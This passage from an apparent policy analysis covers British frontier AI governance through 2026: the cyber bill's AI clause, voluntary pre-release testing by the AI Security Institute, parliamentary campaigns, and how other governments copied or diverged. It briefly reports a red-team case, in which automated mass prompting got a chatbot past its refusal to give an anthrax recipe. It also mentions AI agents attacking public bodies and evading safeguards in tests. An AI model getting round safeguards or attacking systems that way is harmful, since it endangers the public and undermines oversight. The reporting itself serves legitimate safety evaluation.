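The nearest thing to a binding rule was in a bill about computer security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the duties of organisations that provide essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. In a Lords debate in July, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the government explained that the bill would also regulate:

- data centres above a certain size
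- "large load controllers", which manage the flow of electricity to and from smart appliances
- medium-sized and large firms that run other organisations' IT

A regulated organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that data centres and some technology firms would have to tell customers who were probably affected. Organisations would have to report some breaches even if their services kept running.

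The bill as ministers first drafted it placed none of these duties on a company merely for training a powerful model. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not have to explain how it happened.

Ministers at first defended not naming AI in the bill's reporting rules. When an MP tried to add it in February 2026, the minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority. The MP withdrew the amendment, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a record of the debate.

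The pressure grew in the following months. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament), for emergencies in which a minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had contributed to a serious security failure. The Commons had not considered it by early June. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that by September peers were asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Howse (2026) found in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra AI controls* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

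On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation, which is made under powers in an Act.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the same clause as far more sweeping. She thought it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refused. The power would reach developers through their customers, so if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith objected that ministers had introduced the power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving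 Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it.

The two accounts are compatible, because a clause that leaves the details until later can look modest or sweeping depending on what the reader expects ministers to do with it. If Smith is right about its scope, this would be the first British law that could compel a frontier developer to submit to tests. But ministers would have to choose to use it, and it probably wouldn't cover a model with no users in British essential services. That would exclude most of the models that companies keep for their own research, the kind that most worried the Institute's directors in November.

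The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. It was still not law at the time of Reynolds's interview.

### How voluntary access works

The "early or priority access" that Sunak announced in 2023 has no fixed meaning. In practice a company decides which model to share, how long before release to share it, and on what terms. The Institute's staff test the model and tell the company what they found. The company then decides whether to strengthen the model's safeguards, delay the launch or do nothing.

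People soon disagreed about whether the companies were keeping their promises. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let the Institute test a model before release. By January 2025, the Institute had tested at least a few models before release.

Another dispute was about openness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about testing and managing severe risks. In a letter organised by PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier development, more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing full details of the safety tests. The politicians could make this complaint only because the commitments were public, and they had no regulator to take it to.

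After Anthropic declined to submit its newest model in September 2026, ministers spent several weeks trying to keep the arrangement going. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that they had worked with the companies and the American government to "retain access", including at the UN in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Narayan confirmed that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

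The Institute has few options when a company refuses to share a model before release, because it cannot demand the model, fine the company or stop the launch. Its staff can ask ministers to apply pressure, or test the product once it is public, by which time any harm may have begun. They can also publish what they find, though embarrassing a company may make it less willing to share the next model.

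A Commons committee examined these weaknesses in November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised the Institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the Institute and a company disagreed about safety. The last of these is the most serious, because even a company that provides every model on time can still ignore the results. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of:

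- a legal power to obtain access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- adequate controls on models that companies use internally before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- enough protection for whistleblowers

Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belonged to the governing party. They recommended several kinds of law together, among them a duty on developers to prevent harm.

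### The argument for understanding AI before regulating it

In his Imperial College speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan defended the government's priorities by pointing to the history of factory regulation. He said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws.

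Recent history partly supports this argument. A law passed in 2023 would probably have focused on testing models before their public release. Parliament would already have had to amend it to cover models that companies use internally, and recognising that need required people who understood the technology.

But the factory inspectorate is an awkward example for a government that puts off legislation. Parliament created it through the Factory Act of 1833, which gave inspectors the right to enter mills and the power to enforce the rules. They learned about conditions in the mills partly because owners could not keep them out. The Institute has far more technical knowledge than the first four inspectors started with, but it can examine a company's models only if the company agrees to give it access.

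Sunak's reason for waiting has also become less convincing. He started with almost no frontier AI expertise in the ministry, while Narayan had more than 100 technical specialists at the Institute and almost three years of test results. If ignorance was the obstacle, ministers should have been getting closer to a law. In December, Reynolds said that no country could regulate AI alone and that the companies might withhold their models. He did not claim that Britain understood too little about AI to regulate it. The policy had stayed much the same while the main reason for it changed, as someone who thought Bletchley was only talk would have predicted.

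### Whether dependence on companies discourages regulation

According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials feared a new regulator could make the Institute lose its early access to American models. If the officials are right, the Taskforce's founders built the government's expertise in a way that also discourages regulation. The government learns about frontier AI mainly because companies let it, so a minister considering a law has to ask whether the companies would stop. This can make ministers cautious even if no company makes a threat.

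Reynolds seemed to have a wider fear, that a developer might keep its models out of Britain altogether and businesses and public services would lose them too. This could be dangerous as well as expensive. A model that is good at finding security flaws helps defenders repair them, and British hospitals would be worse off if criminals abroad had such a model and the hospitals did not. Ministers would have this worry even if the Institute had never existed, so the choices of 2023 explain only part of their reluctance.

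Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She treats the delays as a drawback of regulation. Yet Britain had no frontier AI law, and the rate in the EU, which did, was only four percentage points higher. The comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, because the EU also has stricter rules on data and competition, and Britain is a smaller market that companies could more easily do without. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that such a law would cut a country off from most new models.

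Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. If it made testing a condition of sale, a company that withdrew from testing would lose its British customers. That would make the Institute less dependent on goodwill, but it would work only if those customers were worth more to the company than avoiding the tests. The condition would be hardest to impose on the most valuable models, because Britain would also suffer most from losing them.

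### Campaigning in Parliament

Some members of the AI safety community worked inside government, while others tried to get Parliament to force the government to act. On 11 September 2026 the campaign group ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence in Britain. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party and other groups, and make up roughly one in twenty members of the two houses.

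The letter supported a bill that Sobel had introduced three days earlier to prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems. He used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) noted that American legislators had a similar proposal. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and bills of this kind rarely become law without its help.

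In October, Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, wanted binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement to control them. In November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, quoted Lake's appeal to "act while we still can". Campaigners had already helped arrange a debate on AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs discuss a subject without deciding on it.

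Support for legislation extended beyond people worried about superintelligence. In September Parliament's joint committee on human rights asked for a comprehensive AI bill and a new statutory oversight system, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In 2023 people worried about discrimination had often competed with people worried about extinction for ministers' attention. Three years later both groups had allies in Parliament who wanted binding rules, though not necessarily the same ones.

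Neither route had produced a frontier AI law by December 2026. The insiders had more to show for their work, with an institution, a large staff and a record of tests. But civil servants cannot campaign against their own ministers' policy, and the Institute's staff also need the companies' cooperation. ControlAI had neither constraint, so it could ask for a ban, but it had no test results from unreleased models to offer ministers.

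The campaigners' best evidence of influence is the cyber bill. In February the government refused to mention AI in the bill's reporting rules, but in October, after months of amendments and letters, it proposed an AI clause itself. Alarming news during those months might have changed ministers' minds even without the campaign. Breese mentions reports of AI agents attacking public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly.

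The signatories of ControlAI's letter accepted Reynolds's point that a British ban would not stop a company from building superintelligence in California, so they also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to assemble "a coalition of the willing". They disagreed with Reynolds about what Britain should do in the meantime.

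## What other governments copied and what they did not

Jonathan Reynolds and the campaigners for a ban on superintelligence agreed that Britain could not control frontier AI alone. Sunak's actions in 2023 would therefore matter much more if other governments followed him. They could have copied the expert institute, its methods of testing models, the frontier-risk framing, or simply the speed at which he acted.

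### The institutes that followed

The United States announced an AI safety institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. Japan opened one in February 2024 and Singapore in May. South Korea and Canada followed that November, France in January 2025 and Australia in 2026.

The United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India all chose the name "AI safety institute" within about 15 months of Sunak's Royal Society speech. The shared name is good evidence of imitation. ChatGPT could have led any of these governments to pay for research or appoint a regulator, but it doesn't explain why they chose the same name.

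Other governments copied less of the structure. Hogarth had run a new unit and reported to the prime minister, but most of these governments gave the job to an existing organisation. The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Japan in an agency for promoting information technology, and South Korea in a state research laboratory. Singapore gave the title to a university research centre. France coordinated the work of four public bodies without creating a new legal entity.

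*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries and says Britain often helped set them up. The New York Times profile in The Star names eight: the United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. The totals depend on what counts as an institute, since India's is a hub for universities and other partners, and China's is an association of existing organisations. They are a better measure of how widely the idea spread than of how many governments can test a frontier model.

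No other government matched Britain's spending. The British institute gets about eight times as much a year as its American counterpart. The Times compared the American body's 2026 budget with £360 million (about $480 million) of British money, a ratio of 48 to one, but the British sum probably covers several years. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year.

The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The European Commission's AI Office planned to have more than 140, but only one of its five original units worked on AI safety.

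### Access to unreleased models

Britain's early access to Mythos would be hard for other governments to copy. They can buy computers and hire researchers, but they cannot make an American company hand over an unreleased model. Companies probably have little reason to give a dozen governments the same access, because each extra tester takes up staff time and is another possible source of leaks.

Even Britain's access depended partly on Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph story, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the Institute new models before release. The administration had changed its mind by October. If the Telegraph was right, Anthropic's refusal in September may have had more to do with the US request than with its opinion of the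 British government.

British ministers could raise the matter with American officials they knew well, and they still needed weeks to get the decision reversed. A country that hopes to follow the British approach but has weaker ties to the American government might not get a similar decision reversed at all.

### A network without "safety" in its name

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, and the network began work that November. AISI lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Australia joined more than a year before it opened an institute, so membership shows interest more than ability. China and India are not members.

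In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American hosts had already dropped "safety" from the name of their institute, and the network's new name probably made it easier for them to stay. Two months later, NIST (2026) said that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

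The members produced their first joint guidance at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the steps. An evaluator decides what they want to learn from the test, chooses suitable benchmarks, and records the settings and scoring rules so that others can compare the results. The evaluator also tries to get the model's best performance, because a careless tester can make a dangerous model look harmless by giving it too little time or poor tools. Detailed logs help evaluators catch mistakes in the test itself.

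Other countries contributed alongside Britain. The guidance built on an American document, and several members added work of their own. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product, including its tools and users, instead of the model alone. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. The French wrote about how to test with too little money, staff and access, as most members must. They advised starting from the decision that a test will inform, running tests that need few resources first, and going further only if those find something.

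### Who uses the British methods

The Institute's testing software, Inspect, was the easiest thing to copy because the Institute gave it away. Governments and developers had taken it up by late 2024, and Apollo Research, METR and the research group Epoch AI also adopted it. The Taskforce had learned from small non-profits such as Apollo, and the Institute in turn gave them better tools than most could have afforded to build.

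A shared program lets researchers in Singapore and London ask a model the same questions and score its answers the same way. Members of the network tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024, testing its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages. The model and subjects were convenient choices because Meta had published the model's weights, so nobody needed the company's permission, and none of the subjects was secret.

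The more sensitive work is harder to pass on. The Times reporter watched Xander Davies's team ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually supplied a list of equipment and a recipe. Another government could write a similar algorithm, but it would also need people who could tell whether the recipe would work and a safe way to handle the answer.

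CEPA praises the Institute for publishing its methods and findings on Inspect, while the Times says the Institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Both accounts can be true, since foreign governments get the general tools for free but probably not the tests they most want.

Other governments also get some of the benefit of British testing without doing any themselves. According to CEPA, the Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before release. The fixes protected people in Denmark and Brazil as well as in Britain, so those countries might reasonably question the value of a second institute. The best argument for one is that Britain could lose its access to models, as nearly happened in 2026, or might not look for the dangers that worry other countries most.

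### Frontier risk from Seoul to Delhi

The Seoul summit followed Bletchley most closely. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on their own thresholds. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. The hosts put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety.

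When President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he shifted the agenda from safety towards investment, jobs, the environment and AI for public services. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

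Britain and the United States both refused to sign but gave different reasons. Vance warned against heavy regulation. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not properly address national security. On that account, Britain stayed out partly because other countries had moved away from AI safety, the subject it had brought to Bletchley Park. The explanation was awkward because the government was about to remove "safety" from its own institute's name.

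India named its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and built it around "people, planet and progress". One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, while others covered skills, science, economic development and access to computing power. Those priorities made sense for governments that have no leading AI company and worry that their citizens will be left out.

Each host had therefore given frontier risk less prominence than the last. The scientific report that Sunak proposed fared better, because Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues kept publishing it even as the summit's name changed. But by early 2026, Bletchley had not kept the world's attention on catastrophic risk.

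### The declarations of autumn 2026

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September 2026. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries was 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Britain, the United States, China and France were not on the original list.

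The signatories called for several measures that were not in the Bletchley Declaration. They wanted companies' safety procedures to include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when models crossed certain thresholds.

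Only ten of the original 20 countries had signed at Bletchley in their own right. Norway and Finland, whose leaders head the list, were not among the 28 that did. Iceland and Moldova are outside the network of institutes but signed the same demands as Canada and Singapore, so a government can ask for compulsory tests without having its own testers. But the text does not mention AI that improves itself, the danger that Burnham stressed two months later with the Institute's letter in hand.

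Macron gathered about 50 participants, most of them by video, for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Burnham joined the meeting. The list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and was still open to others. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

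The governments explicitly named loss of control. The developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. But much of this was vague. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text set no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

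The Paris Call got more detailed promises than Bletchley did, but from far fewer governments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits several earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the September statement, but not Bletchley.

### The United States

Outside Britain, the British approach should have had its best chance in America, which had most of the frontier AI companies and safety researchers. America also had people from the AI safety community in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal departments. Paul Christiano, from the Taskforce's advisory board, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

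These fellows advised many officials and legislators who also had other responsibilities, while Hogarth's researchers worked in one unit with a single purpose. The American approach could influence more decisions, but it was less likely to produce a team that could test a model.

The United States was ahead of Britain on binding rules before the summit began. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computation at the time. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, a power the British government did not have.

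Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute had no more basis in law than Biden's order, but Labour wanted to keep it. Biden's AI policy had become a partisan issue, and Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal it.

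The American centre still existed in late 2026 but was in poor condition. In April it got a new director, who lost the job within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI, one of the companies it was supposed to test, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

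Two former officials told the agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics affect the findings, while others hoped it would bring attention and funding. Hogarth's direct line to Sunak helped because Sunak wanted to hear about the risks, but a unit that answers to a leader who doesn't want to hear about them may be worse off than one in an obscure agency.

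Trump's own position was unclear. In May 2026 his officials were considering rules for vetting models that somewhat resembled the British approach. They finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre changed its name again to match. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord that day. Trump wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies, and his administration did not say how it would check this. Yet ten days later his AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their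 models.

Some American rules lasted longer than Biden's order, but they came from the states. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. New York followed in December. Trump told federal lawyers that month to challenge state AI laws, but he could not revoke them himself. The most useful American lesson for campaigners is probably that going through the president was quick and produced a stronger rule than anything in Britain, but it also let the next president revoke that rule in a day.

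### The European Union and China

The EU's approach was slower. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, as a law about risky uses of AI. The European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the text that December. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

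The EU's AI Act placed legal duties on AI developers, which Britain did not do. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code on how to comply lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers should examine. The main gap, which worried the Institute's directors, is that these duties may not apply to a model that a company never puts on the European market.

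The Bletchley summit did not cause the EU AI Act and did little to ease its passage. Less than three weeks after signing the Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Their resistance supports the view that Sunak benefited from having few national champions. It also illustrates how poorly signing the Declaration predicted what a government would do next.

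China had its own AI policy before its officials arrived at Bletchley Park. Rules that took effect in August 2023 made many providers of public chatbots complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. The rules were largely meant to control the content these chatbots produced. In October, two weeks before the summit, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave more weight to the rights of developing countries.

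Several Chinese research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes. It is the closest Chinese equivalent of the British body, but it is a coalition rather than a central team of government testers. That July, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials were willing to discuss catastrophic risk with the British, but did not accept that Britain, or a network that included the United States, should organise the response.

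### Copying Britain or reacting to the same events

Australia is the clearest case of direct influence. Jade Leung met government leaders there in 2025, and the country opened an institute in 2026. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told the Times that the British institute had become a template. Shen had an interest in thinking so because she had helped organise Leung's visit, and Australia had already promised in Seoul to cooperate more closely and had joined the network. The visit may have hastened Australia's decision to open an institute or improved the institute's design without being the reason for the decision.

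Britain's influence on other governments is hard to separate from other causes, as in Japan. Japan opened its institute three months after Bletchley and gave it the British name. But in May 2023, before Sunak announced his summit, Japan had used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Japanese government would probably have created something without Britain's example, but that example is the likely reason it created a safety institute.

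The declarations of autumn 2026 look much more like a response to events. The September signatories wrote that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real systems. Macron's behaviour is even better evidence. In February 2025 he hosted the summit that turned away from safety, and 21 months later he hosted a meeting about loss of control. He had known about Bletchley before both meetings, but the news had changed between them.

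Both causes contributed to other governments' interest in April 2026, after the Institute tested Mythos. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the Institute. She was praising her own department's work, but the account is believable. An alarming model made other governments want a testing team, and Britain already had one they could learn from.

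Kendall hoped to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. That could spread testing skills, but most of the companies that need testing are American or Chinese. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead, provided it gets the United States and China on board.

### How fast the others moved

Britain's speed in opening an institute was fairly ordinary. Canada announced funding for its institute in April 2024 and opened it in November, taking the same seven months as Britain took from funding the Taskforce to founding the Institute. South Korea opened its institute about six months after its president pledged to do so at the Seoul summit. Britain was unusual in already having a research team at work and promises of access from the leading companies when its institute opened.

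South Korea also shows that a government can move quickly and still legislate. In December 2024, a month after its institute opened, its parliament passed an AI act that includes safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. The act took effect in January 2026. Japan also passed an AI law in 2025, but it has no penalties.

The table compares these governments on the conditions that helped Sunak. No other leader in it had both Sunak's personal interest in frontier risk in 2023 and his freedom to spend money on it.

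| Government | What it shared with Britain | What it lacked | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A president who could act by order, leading developers, many safety researchers | Presidential control of spending, agreement between the parties | Small institute; reporting duty revoked in 2025; binding laws in some states |
| Japan | A prime minister active on AI through the G7 | A leading frontier developer | Institute inside an existing agency; law without penalties |
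| Singapore | A strong executive, good relations with Washington and Beijing | A leading frontier developer | Gave the role to a university centre; signed the September call |
| South Korea | A president with a summit to host | Early access to American models | Institute in a state laboratory; binding AI act |
| Canada | Well-known safety researchers, membership of the Five Eyes | A budget on the British scale | Institute; signed the September call and the Paris Call |
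| Australia | Membership of the Five Eyes | A leading frontier developer | Institute in 2026, after British advice |
| France | A strong president with a personal interest in AI | Freedom from a national champion's interests | Coordinated existing bodies; turned the 2025 summit from safety; hosted the Paris Call |
| European Union | Concern about foundation models in 2023 | A single leader who could act alone | Binding law, enforceable from August 2026 |
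| China | A strong executive, leading developers | American trust | Its own rules, an association of existing bodies and separate diplomacy |
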